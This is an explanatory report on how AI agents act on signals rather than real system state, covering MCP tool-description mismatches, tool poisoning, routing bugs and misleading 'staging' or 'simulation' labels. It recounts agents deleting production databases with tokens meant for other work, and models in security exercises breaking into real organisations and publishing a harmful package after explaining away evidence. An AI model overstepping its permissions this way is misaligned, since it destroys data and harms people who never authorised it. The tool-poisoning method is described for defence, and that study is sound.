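# Whether AI agents check the real state of a system before acting

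## What an AI agent sees of the system it acts on

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text or an image, which the model uses to choose its next action. People use agents to write code, administer servers, update business records and operate websites. The agent cannot directly inspect the system it changes. It receives only information about the system, such as a tool's description, a server's name, a screenshot, a note from last week or the word "success", and any of these can differ from the system's real state.

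The system state is the actual condition of the system. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of agents, counts files, running processes and the condition of external network services as part of it. A signal is anything that stands in for the state, such as a description, a label, a screen, a stored note, a status readout or a report.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, the definitions of the available tools and a few details of the environment, such as the current working directory. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and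 queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of requesting another call. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the basic loop has no step that checks whether that file is on the disk.

The model therefore both observes and acts on the system through the harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness. They divide the harness into six parts, including an observation interface that turns terminal output, screenshots and server responses into something the model can use. They also point out that a tool call is only a proposal until the harness has validated and dispatched it.

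An invented case will show what this amounts to. An engineer at a retailer writes to an agent: "Delete the unused test database." The agent lists the databases, finds one with the name orders_test, reads a connection count of zero, calls the delete tool, receives the word "deleted" and reports that the job is done. Along the way it has relied on:

- the engineer's sentence, which presupposes that there is exactly one unused test database
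- the name and description of the delete tool, including a line about an automatic backup
- the harness's statement of which cloud account the tools connect to
- the output of the list tool, with the name orders_test and the tag "env: test"
- a stored note from an earlier session: "orders_test no longer in use"
- the connection count
- the response "deleted"

The engineer relies on one more signal, the agent's closing message.

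Tool descriptions, tool results and stored notes can be less reliable than they look. The Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard by which servers offer tools and their descriptions to agents, defines a tool's description as human-readable text. It requires client software to distrust annotations about a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. Tool results may also be incomplete. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on medical-records tasks where the tool returned only part of a patient's record by default. The agents were often unaware that data was missing and carried on with what they had. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that existing memory systems record conclusions from noisy observations as plain fact, which loses the original uncertainty.

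### Partial observability

The technical name for this situation is partial observability. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, use a notation that, without its time indices, fits on one line:

$$s' = T(s, a), \qquad o = \Omega(s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $T$ is the rule by which the system moves to its new state $s'$, and $o$ is the observation that comes back. The agent receives $o$ but never $s$ or $s'$. This does harm when different states produce the same observation. Suppose the retailer's backup service stopped running in August. Deleting orders_test returns "deleted", as it would have in July, but now nobody can restore the data.

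Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, measured how much the missing information matters. They built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform for company IT records, in which background workflows react to changes. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment leaves him with more than three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers his clearance by one level. That change triggers a second workflow, which removes equipment above his new clearance. The agent receives only success messages.

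The researchers ran four models on 50 long tasks, once with the ordinary tool responses and once with an additional log of every database field that had changed. With tool responses alone, GPT-5.1 completed one task (2%) without breaking a constraint, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed two (4%). With the log, they completed seven (14%) and fifteen (30%). These counts are too small to give the exact ratios much weight, but all four models improved. Most tasks still failed with the log, so poor visibility explains only part of the problem. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better on the same tasks, though they still receive the same success messages.

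### How a signal comes apart from the state

A signal may never have measured what its name suggests. The connection count for orders_test covers only currently open connections, but the engineer cares whether anybody uses the database. A reporting job that connects for ten minutes on the first of each month leaves the count at zero on every other day. Reading the count more often would hardly help, because the count is accurate. The tag "env: test" has a similar weakness, because somebody typed it when creating the database and it doesn't show what colleagues have stored there since.

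Other signals are accurate but refer to the wrong object. Suppose the retailer has one database called orders_test in its Frankfurt account and another in Dublin. If the engineer means the Frankfurt one but the agent's credentials open the Dublin one, every reading the agent gets is correct but describes the wrong database. Such confusion is common. Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of the errors in their tests to models mixing up human-readable names with the unique identifiers the database uses. In the file-system tasks that Song and colleagues studied, agents lost track of their working directory and ran commands in the wrong place. This accounted for 23% of the failures of GPT-4.1 and 10% of those of o3, both models from 2025.

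A signal can also be out of date. The note about orders_test dates from March, but a colleague connected the returns service to orders_test in June. Even a small change can make it harmful to rely on an old reading. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested edits to Python files that identified the code to replace by line number. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, the edit silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials.

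Finally, a signal may report the request rather than its result. The response "deleted" can mean only that the service has accepted the job, which then fails a minute later because another process holds a lock. The valve light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misled its operators in this way. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) separate the "response channel", which is what the agent sees, from the "effect channel", which is what happened on the server, and stress that the two can disagree in either direction. A compound operation may apply half of its changes and return a success code. Or an operation may succeed but its response gets lost on the network, so the agent sees a timeout and tries again.

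### What a check has to establish

A precondition is something that must be true of the state for an action to be right. For the deletion, the identifier in the call must belong to the database that the engineer meant, nothing may depend on that database, and a usable backup must exist if the company requires one. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) counted how often coding agents act on false preconditions in *StateMirror*. In 4,398 public runs of an agent called SWE-agent, they confirmed that 9,595 tool calls, about 8% of the total, rested on a false assumption, such as that a file existed or a module was installed. About 44% of the runs contained at least one such call. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers found candidates through error messages and so would have missed the worst cases, in which a call rested on a false assumption and ran anyway.

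A postcondition is what must be true after an action if it worked. Here, the postcondition is that the database with that identifier no longer exists and all the others still do. Mansoor and colleagues note that software cannot derive a postcondition from the call alone, so someone who knows the task has to write it, and that a careless one accepts half-finished work. In their invoice task, a check that only looks for a new row would accept a row with the wrong amount.

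An agent can test a postcondition with a read-back, a fresh query of the state after the action. The agent calls the list tool again and looks for the identifier. The usefulness of this check depends on where the second answer comes from. If both tools connect to the Dublin account, the read-back will confirm that the database is gone but won't reveal that it was the wrong one. The agent then needs an independent channel, a source of evidence that does not fail for the same reason as the signal under suspicion. The engineer's own console, open on the Frankfurt account, would show which database disappeared. The server's query log would answer the earlier question of whether anyone uses it.

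Deleting the Dublin database is a silent failure, an action that goes wrong without raising an error. Althoubi contrasts this with a clean failure, in which the action does not take effect and the agent finds out and can try something else. If the agent deletes the database and then tells the engineer that the job is done, that claim is a false success. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) uses "silent failure" for the two together and reports a rate for computer-aided design. Agents working in a single shot claimed completion in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 attempts, or 14%, the agent claimed completion and produced a valid solid, but the solid failed at least one check on its content. The uncertainty is wide, roughly 6% to 24%, and design tasks may not resemble database work much.

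### Form, target and effect

A check on an action can test whether the action is well formed, whether its target is the intended one, or whether it took effect. An action can pass two of these checks and fail the third. The Dublin deletion, for example, is well formed and takes full effect, but its target is not the intended one.

A call's form is the easiest thing to check: whether the tool exists, the identifier has the right format, and the required fields are present. This requires only the call and some facts about the tools. Althoubi's checker for shell commands caught half of invalid commands by testing the syntax and whether the program exists, with no false alarms. Adding a test of each command's options raised the share to 95.8%, but the checker then also flagged 10% of valid commands.

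Checking the target is harder, since a delete call looks the same whether the identifier belongs to a test database or to the live one. Althoubi says his checker has no access to the model's intent and does not assess whether a change is the right one. A partial substitute is to require the call to include a description of its target. In his trials, edits that quoted the exact code to replace never went silently wrong, because an edit failed to apply if its quotation no longer matched. Edits that gave only a function's name changed a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time. A delete tool could likewise require the owner and creation date along with the identifier, and reject the call if they don't match. But this would catch the mix-up between Frankfurt and Dublin only if the agent got the owner and date from somewhere other than Dublin's list.

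The effect is a matter of the state afterwards, and the read-back is the usual way to check it.

### Why agents cannot check everything

Checks take time, and how much depends heavily on the method. The automatic look-ups that Shan and colleagues built took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, while the strongest language model they tried as a judge took 17.73 seconds. Checks can also cost money. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, adding the change log raised the cost of a task from $0.14 to $0.41 with GPT-5.1 and from $1.79 to $3.60 with Sonnet 4.5. Better tools can offset some of the cost. Song and colleagues changed the tools in their tests to report more about the state, do some routine computation and run the agent's likely next call in advance. Average costs fell by 7% to 18%, which the researchers credit to the advance calls because they spared agents some steps. Costs rose by 29%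 to 33% in the medical-records work, however, because agents now read records they had previously missed. Roughly, a check is worth making when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the time and money it takes.

Even if checks used no extra resources, they could still mislead an agent, because a check reads another signal that can differ from the real state in all the same ways. Suppose the agent deletes the correct orders_test database and then lists the databases to confirm, but the list tool reads a copy of the catalogue that is a minute behind and still shows orders_test. The agent concludes that the deletion failed and repeats it. If a colleague has just created a new orders_test and the tool deletes by name, the second deletion destroys the new database. Mansoor and colleagues let their check return "unknown" as well as true or false, so that the harness can wait and check again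 before repeating an action. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a paper on software that attaches warnings to suspicious tool results, acknowledges that a false alarm can itself lead an agent to take a harmful action, even when the warning is only advice.

The number of checks matters less than whether a new check could contradict the earlier ones. For orders_test, rereading the name, the tag and the note adds almost nothing, since all three may reflect what one person believed in March. Ninety days of query logs would show the monthly reporting job that queries it.

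## Tool descriptions that do not match what the tool does

The description of the delete tool in the retailer's case mentioned an automatic backup. If the tool makes no backup, the agent cannot find this out before calling it, because agents choose tools by their descriptions and never see the code.

### How an agent picks a tool

Under the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated July 2026, a server sends the harness a definition of each tool it offers (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The definition contains a name, a text description and an input schema, which lists the fields of a call and their types. It may also include hints about the tool's behaviour. The model reads these definitions in its prompt, and when it calls a tool, the server runs its own code.

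Software can check a call against the input schema, but the protocol has no step that compares the description with the code. Some facts reach the model only through the description. For example, the specification recommends that a server that creates temporary shopping baskets state in the description how long they last. If a developer shortens that period from 24 hours to one hour and forgets to update the description, agents will keep planning around 24 hours.

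*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449 of them and missing descriptions of return values in 3,093. The wording of a description also affects which tool a model chooses. When functionally equivalent servers competed for the same requests, models chose the one whose description met the researchers' quality standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This rewards developers who write clearly, but presumably also those who exaggerate.

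### What counts as a mismatch

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the problem a formal definition. They treat a tool $T$ as a pair: everything the model can read about it (name, input schema and description) and the code that runs. The tool has a description-code inconsistency, or DCI, when

$$\mathrm{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

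Here $\Phi$ stands for the tool's function and $\Psi$ for its effects on the environment. A tool is inconsistent if its actual function differs from the described one, or if it has an effect that the description leaves out. The definition is stricter about functions than about effects, because a description may list effects that the tool doesn't have. For example, a log file that the description mentions but the code never writes does not make the tool inconsistent.

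The definition covers the retailer's missing backup only if the backup counts as part of the tool's function. It probably does, since Shi and colleagues treat a missing confirmation prompt in another tool as a missing function.

They divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate each with a tool for finding files.

| Subtype | What the model reads | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
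| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder's permissions to every user, then searches |
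| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to an outside server |

The subtypes overlap. A search of cloud storage sends the query to an outside server, so it could also count as data leakage. The researchers assigned each case to one primary subtype for their statistics.

State mutation is especially hard for an agent to notice. If a search tool also changes permissions, the search still returns the right files, and repeating it would return them again. To discover the new permissions, the agent would have to check them without any reason to think the tool had changed them.

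### How common mismatches are

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker, which compares descriptions with code without running the tools. It first gathers the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, the project's own helper functions up to three levels deep, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions. It then gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the seven subtypes as a guide.

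When the researchers asked the model whether a description was consistent with the code, it found only 47% of the inconsistent tools in a test set. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were consistent. DCIChecker therefore uses both questions and accepts the answer if the two replies agree, including on the subtype. If they disagree, as they did in 38% of the test cases, the program sends the model a third query that includes the reasoning behind both replies and requests a verdict.

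DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) from 2,214 public Python servers for mismatched descriptions. But 2,170 of the tools had no description to check. Among the 17,030 that had one, 11.2% were flagged. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool, and the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of all cases.

To test the checker's accuracy, the researchers examined 400 of its verdicts by hand, half on flagged tools and half on unflagged ones. They found 8 false alarms and 5 misses, and report 96% precision and 97% recall. The recall figure is too high for the full dataset, where unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. Five misses in 200 unflagged tools is 2.5%, which would mean about 380 misses among the 15,123 tools that passed. On that basis, the checker found around 83% of the inconsistent tools, and the true share of inconsistent tools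 among those with a description is nearer 13% than 11%. With only five misses to extrapolate from, any share from 11% to 16% is plausible.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. The four functional subtypes together accounted for 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the remaining 24.8%.

How much harm these mismatches do is less clear, because Shi and colleagues did not run agents on the tools. They read the code of selected cases and worked out what could go wrong. One tool is described as offering weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates, which an agent would probably notice. Another places orders on a trading exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. A third is described as a local PDF converter but uploads the file to an outside service. In the last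 two cases, the agent sees what it expected, because the order goes through and the converted text comes back. How often agents run into trouble this way has not been measured.

### Honest drift and deliberate deception

Many mismatches probably have innocent causes. A developer may change the code without updating the description, or describe a planned feature and never build it. The large share of overclaimed functions fits this explanation, although Shi and colleagues did not investigate motives.

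In tool poisoning, an attacker deliberately puts instructions for the model into a tool's description, which enters the prompt along with every other tool definition. These instructions can change how the agent uses a different, harmless tool, even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tried such attacks on four popular applications with three models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most combinations of application and model, the attacks worked in more than half of the runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes recognised that the instructions were abnormal but followed them anyway. Each combination had only five runs, so the results show that the attack was feasible but don't give a precise success rate, and later models may resist it better.

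An attacker can also wait until the user has approved a harmless tool and then change it. Li and Gao found that the applications fetched updated definitions without validating them. Control of a server can also pass to someone else. Li and Gao found 516 registry entries that pointed to deleted or renamed GitHub accounts that a stranger could have claimed. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces this kind of weakness to the protocol, which does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically or protect their content against alteration. The harness trusts a server because of its web address or its location on the disk.

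In public registries, poisoned descriptions seem to be much rarer than inaccurate ones. Shi and colleagues found mismatches on 775 of 2,214 servers, while Li and Gao found only 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in four registries in mid-2025, most of them demonstrations. Li and Gao's filter looked for typical phrases and attention-grabbing tags, so it would have missed subtler attacks.

A harness that scans only for attacks will miss most mismatches between tools and their descriptions. When Shi and colleagues ran two MCP security scanners on 197 confirmed mismatches, one flagged 50 and the other 21. DCIChecker flagged 192, but the comparison favours it because the researchers drew the test cases from its verdicts.

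### Two tools with the same name

Even an accurate description doesn't help if the harness sends the call to a different tool. Li and Gao found this fault in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They connected two servers that each offered a tool called send_email. Cursor put the server's name in front of each tool's name so that the model could tell them apart. The log shows that the model chose the second server's tool, but Cursor ignored the prefix and called the first server's tool. It always called whichever tool came first in its list. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

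When two servers offer tools with the same name, Cursor can send a request to the wrong server. Sometimes this causes an error. In a post on Cursor's forum, *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly*, a user had connected GitHub and Linear, which both offer a tool called list_issues. Requests meant for Linear went to GitHub's tool and failed because it required an extra field. When the two servers are copies of each other, the request runs on the wrong one without an error. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post about a version from November 2025, a user was running administrator commands on several machines, and Cursor sent commands meant for one machine to another.

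Suppose the retailer has one MCP server for its Frankfurt account and another for Dublin, with identical tools and Dublin first in the list. The agent chooses the Frankfurt delete tool, and the harness deletes the Dublin database. The agent then calls the Frankfurt list tool to check the deletion, but this call also goes to Dublin, where orders_test is gone. The agent's transcript refers to Frankfurt throughout, so an engineer who reviews it will find nothing wrong.

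The evidence that Cursor has fixed the fault is incomplete. In *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system*, a thread about a version from January 2026, Cursor replied that version 2.3.21 had fixed it, but that only users with local servers had confirmed this. The user in that thread had remote servers, one of them named "staging", and version 2.3.34 still sent all calls to a single server. Another user reported the fault in version 2.3.41 in *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*. The reply was that version 2.4 should fix it, but the thread ends without confirmation.

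The July 2026 specification recommends that a harness combining several servers distinguish their tools, for example by prefixing each tool's name with a server identifier. It also warns that the names servers give themselves may not be unique. This advice alone would not have prevented the fault in Cursor, which already used prefixes but dropped them when it made the call. *CRITICAL BUG* suggests storing each tool under its full name and raising an error if two full names match.

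A model can confuse tools even when their names are unique. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference*, based on nearly 1,500 MCP servers, gives the example of tools called "search", "web_search", "bing_search" and "google_search". A harness can route calls to all four correctly, but the model can still pick the wrong one.

### What a "read-only" hint is worth

MCP lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as readOnlyHint for a tool that changes nothing and destructiveHint for one that may destroy data. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a harness might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking the user, but request confirmation for a destructive one. A wrong hint can therefore let a destructive call run without anyone reviewing it.

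MCP's rule against relying on hints from untrusted servers protects against malicious developers but not mistaken ones. Shi and colleagues examined a tool for a salaries database that was described as "Execute SQL queries safely". Its code runs any database command without validation and saves the changes. If the developer believed the description, they might well have also marked the tool as read-only, and a harness configured to trust the server would then have run a deletion without requesting approval.

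A fixed hint also works poorly for a tool whose effects depend on the command it receives, such as a database tool that may only read in one call and delete in the next. The Model Context Protocol has a draft proposal for "preflight checks", but whether the protocol should allow annotations that change between calls is still an open question. Other drafts would label tools that read private data, handle untrusted content or can send data out, so that a harness could detect when a session combines all three. The developer would still supply these labels, and someone would have to check them.

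The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the harness show the call's inputs before making it. For the retailer, this would let the engineer spot a wrong database identifier. It wouldn't reveal the missing backup, because the engineer reads the same description as the agent. Confirmation is also weaker if the display leaves out details, and three of the four applications that Li and Gao tested hid a call's arguments and results by default.

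### Remedies and their gaps

A harness can pin a tool's definition by storing a copy when the user approves the tool and asking for approval again if the definition changes. Shen and colleagues recommend signed definitions, which let the harness verify who published the text and that nobody has altered it since. Pinning would catch a poisoned description that arrives in an update, and a signature would expose a stranger who had taken over an abandoned account, unless the stranger also had the signing key.

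Neither method tests whether the description is true. A developer can sign a false description in good faith, and pinning will then preserve the mistake. The code can also change while the description stays the same. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the harness can also pin the software package, but not the outside services the package contacts. The operator of a remote server can replace the code without changing the definition.

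Registries could instead check that each tool's description matches its code before publishing it, as Shi and colleagues propose. This addresses honest mistakes, which signatures do not, and developers could run the same check whenever the code changes. If the estimate of 83% above is about right, a registry using DCIChecker would still let through roughly one inconsistent tool in six. The registry would also need the source code, which operators of commercial remote services may not want to hand over, and would have to trust that the published code is the code that runs. Because DCIChecker reads code without running it, it can also miss behavior that depends on a tool's configuration or on the service the tool contacts, as the researchers acknowledge.

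*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, a defense designed specifically against poisoned tool descriptions. Its method, called isolated planning, sometimes keeps the model from reading all the tool descriptions together. Before each call, Tool-Guard checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If a weather tool's description persuades the agent to send money to a stranger, the payment fails the check and Tool-Guard moves the payment tool to a separate list. From then on, the model plans twice at each step, once with each list, so it does not see the weather tool's description when it considers a payment. The agent can still make legitimate payments.

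The researchers tested the attack on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, with GPT-4o as the planner. They poisoned about 40% of the tools. Five existing defences only partly reduced the attack's success. Tool-Guard reduced it to a level the researchers call negligible, and the agent used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

But Tool-Guard assumes that the attacker changes only the text and that the tools' code works as before. It offers little protection against a tool whose own description is false. The retailer's delete call fits the engineer's request, and its identifier comes from an earlier result, so the call would pass both checks. The false line about the backup is part of the delete tool's description and stays visible whichever list the tool is on.

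Limits on what a tool can do are more dependable here because they apply even if the description is wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend sandboxes, restricted permissions and controls on outgoing data for risky tools. The file-search tool cannot open the folder to everyone if its account cannot change permissions, and it cannot upload the query without network access. The salaries tool could connect with read-only credentials, which would enforce a read-only hint.

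These limits can stop a tool from doing things its description leaves out, but they cannot add a function that the description lists and the developer never wrote. Missing functions of this kind are the most common mismatch. A sandbox would not create the retailer's backup, for example. The agent can instead make the backup with a separate tool and check that the file is in storage before deleting anything.

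## Acting on the labels "staging", "test" and "simulation"

How much the retailer's missing backup matters depends on what orders_test contains. If it holds only invented orders, somebody would have to spend an hour setting it up again, and a sensible engineer might delete it without making a copy. But deleting it would destroy live records if the returns service keeps them there. The agent assumes the orders are invented because of the tag "env: test".

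That tag is an environment label, a name or statement about what kind of system this is. Software teams usually run several copies of a system: a production copy for customers, a staging copy for trying out new releases, and test copies for rougher work. In a simulation, even the other companies and people an agent deals with are fictional. Someone who labels a system "staging", "test" or "simulation" normally means that nobody needs its data, changes stay inside it, no outsider can be harmed, and its operator allows rough treatment of it. Any one of these can be false even when the others are true.

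A wrong label can do more damage than most wrong signals because it affects how the agent interprets everything that follows. An agent that mistakes a live system for a test system may skip the backup, use a password it finds in a file, and dismiss a warning as leftover test data, all of which would be acceptable if the label were right. An agent that believes the label also has less reason to check it, because mistakes in a test system do little harm.

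### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and customer records. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then the most capable model Anthropic sold, according to PocketOS's founder, Crane. Crane described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

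The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. A volume is the unit of storage in which PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, keeps a service's data. The agent needed an access token to delete it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also gave full access to the rest of the account, including permission to delete volumes.

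The agent then sent a single deletion request, apparently assuming it would affect only staging. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the data was gone in nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the request deleted them too. The newest backup PocketOS could still access was three months old.

"Staging" correctly described where the agent was working, but its token could reach the whole account. Crane's post does not specify whether the volume served both environments or the agent had the identifier of the production volume. In either case, the agent applied the label for its session to the volume it acted on.

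A narrower token would have made the deletion fail with an error, and separate backups would have limited the disruption to about an afternoon. If the agent had guessed right, it would still have deleted something without permission, using a token meant for another purpose, but probably nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

Crane is an interested party who blames Cursor and Railway and had already contacted lawyers. He is also the main source for what the agent's instructions were. Railway's own account supports the central facts. A daily.dev summary of its blog post describes an agent that found a token on disk and used it to delete a customer's production database.

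Crane wrote his post before the data was recovered, however, so it doesn't show the final damage. At the time, Railway could not tell him whether it could restore the data, and PocketOS was running on the three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data, using off-site disaster backups according to Particle News. The agent had therefore destroyed every recent copy that PocketOS could reach, but at least one other copy survived.

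Railway also disclosed that a volume deleted through its dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, while its API "ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it", according to the blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware. This difference could have misled a person as easily as an agent. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

### What the confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record".

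Crane can check in the session log whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation. The log can't confirm the claim in the agent's reply that it guessed, because a log of commands doesn't show why the agent acted. A language model explaining its actions afterwards writes the explanation from the transcript, so another model with the same transcript could have written much the same confession.

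Such explanations also change with the question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes in 75% of samples. They then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that it had no permission, although the events in the transcript had not changed.

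Crane's agent was answering an owner who had just lost his data, and it had his rules in its prompt to quote from. It even seems to have confessed to breaking a rule that didn't apply, since the rule it cited forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The guess about staging is still the most likely explanation, because it fits what the agent did. The reasoning the agent wrote before the call would be better evidence, although models don't always write down everything that affects their choices. Rerunning the session with one detail changed, such as a volume clearly marked as production, would be better still, because it would show whether the agent still deletes the volume.

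### Two reports from Reddit

Two later cases rest on posts by individual developers. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования* relays the developer's account from Reddit. Opus 5 deleted the database ten minutes into the work, after a prompt it had suggested itself. The developer restored 96 pages of the project and had to recreate another 21 that had no backup.

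According to the same Rambler account, the project had almost no users and served as a testing ground. The boundary between "live" and "test" was therefore unclear even to a person, and the developer lost little. The account doesn't describe what the agent had seen before it deleted the database, so the case is weak evidence of how the confusion arose.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a Claude Code agent that was rebuilding a test environment called a "mirror" and had been told to leave the live files alone. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, and these pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared out the mirror, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files along with some 7,300 that it was meant to delete. The folder was a test copy, but changes made inside it also affected files outside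 it. The developer's post has since disappeared from Reddit, which makes the details hard to verify.

### Exercises connected to the real internet

In these cases the agent inferred too much from a name, but in a series of security tests at Anthropic, the prompt itself was false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must obtain hidden information from another machine. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, understood the set-up differently, and the machines were connected to the live internet. The prompts did not list which systems the model could attack.

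Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but this figure doesn't measure how often models confuse real systems with simulated ones, because in most runs the model presumably never came across a real system and so its judgement wasn't tested.

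The search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity, although it relied on a Claude model to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first filter had flagged.

Four models were involved, and they differed in what they took the real systems to be.

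| Model | How it interpreted the real systems | What it did with contrary evidence | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | As machines belonging to the exercise | Almost never considered it | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | As a real company that was part of the exercise | Accepted that the company was real and went on | A notice that access was prohibited |
| Mythos 5 | As a simulated internet | Noticed it, then argued its way back to "simulation" | An explicit statement that the host was live |
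| Internal research model | As a sealed replica of the internet | Ran tests, misread them, and stopped much later | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |

The last column comes from experiments described in Anthropic's September assessment. The researchers took a transcript up to a chosen point, changed some of the text and had the model continue from there many times. A simulator supplied the later tool results, so the replays are a better guide to which evidence affected a model's behaviour than to how often it would do harm.

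### Explaining away the evidence

To explain away an observation is to account for it with an extra assumption that leaves the original belief intact. This can be perfectly reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows when:

$$\frac{P(R \mid e)}{P(S \mid e)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(e \mid R)}{P(e \mid S)}$$

$R$ means that the system is real, $S$ that it is simulated, and $e$ is an observation. The last fraction compares how likely the observation is in each case. Designers of security exercises deliberately copy realistic details, so a convincing login page is almost as likely in a simulation as in reality. The fraction is close to 1, so the agent should learn little from the page. Anthropic made this point in July in defence of the models.

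Weak evidence adds up, however. Suppose the prompt makes an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new observation is twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation. After seven independent observations, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of reality. But if the agent weighs each observation separately against the original 99%, it will dismiss every one, however many there are.

An agent can also keep assuming a larger simulation until the assumption fits anything it observes. A perfect replica of the internet would look exactly like the internet, so no observation could count against the assumption that the agent is in one. But the agent should give that assumption a very low probability from the start, since hardly anybody could build such a replica for an exercise.

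Mythos 5 made the first kind of mistake and probably the second. It was trying to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It wrote that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that an upload to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that the registry was simulated. Its reasons included that it did not recognise the authorities behind the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and that the system clock showed 2026. But a model's training data ends before people use it, so a later date than it expects is normal in the real world.

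Mythos 5 published the package more than 1,300 actions later, and 15 real systems installed it. The systems probably belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but the model mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly described them that way only three times, or about 1%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies had not seen the preceding context, which said that this was a simulation, and a model that has read such a statement should need more convincing. The copies also had to say whether the system was real, which 27% of the original model's reasoning passages did not address.

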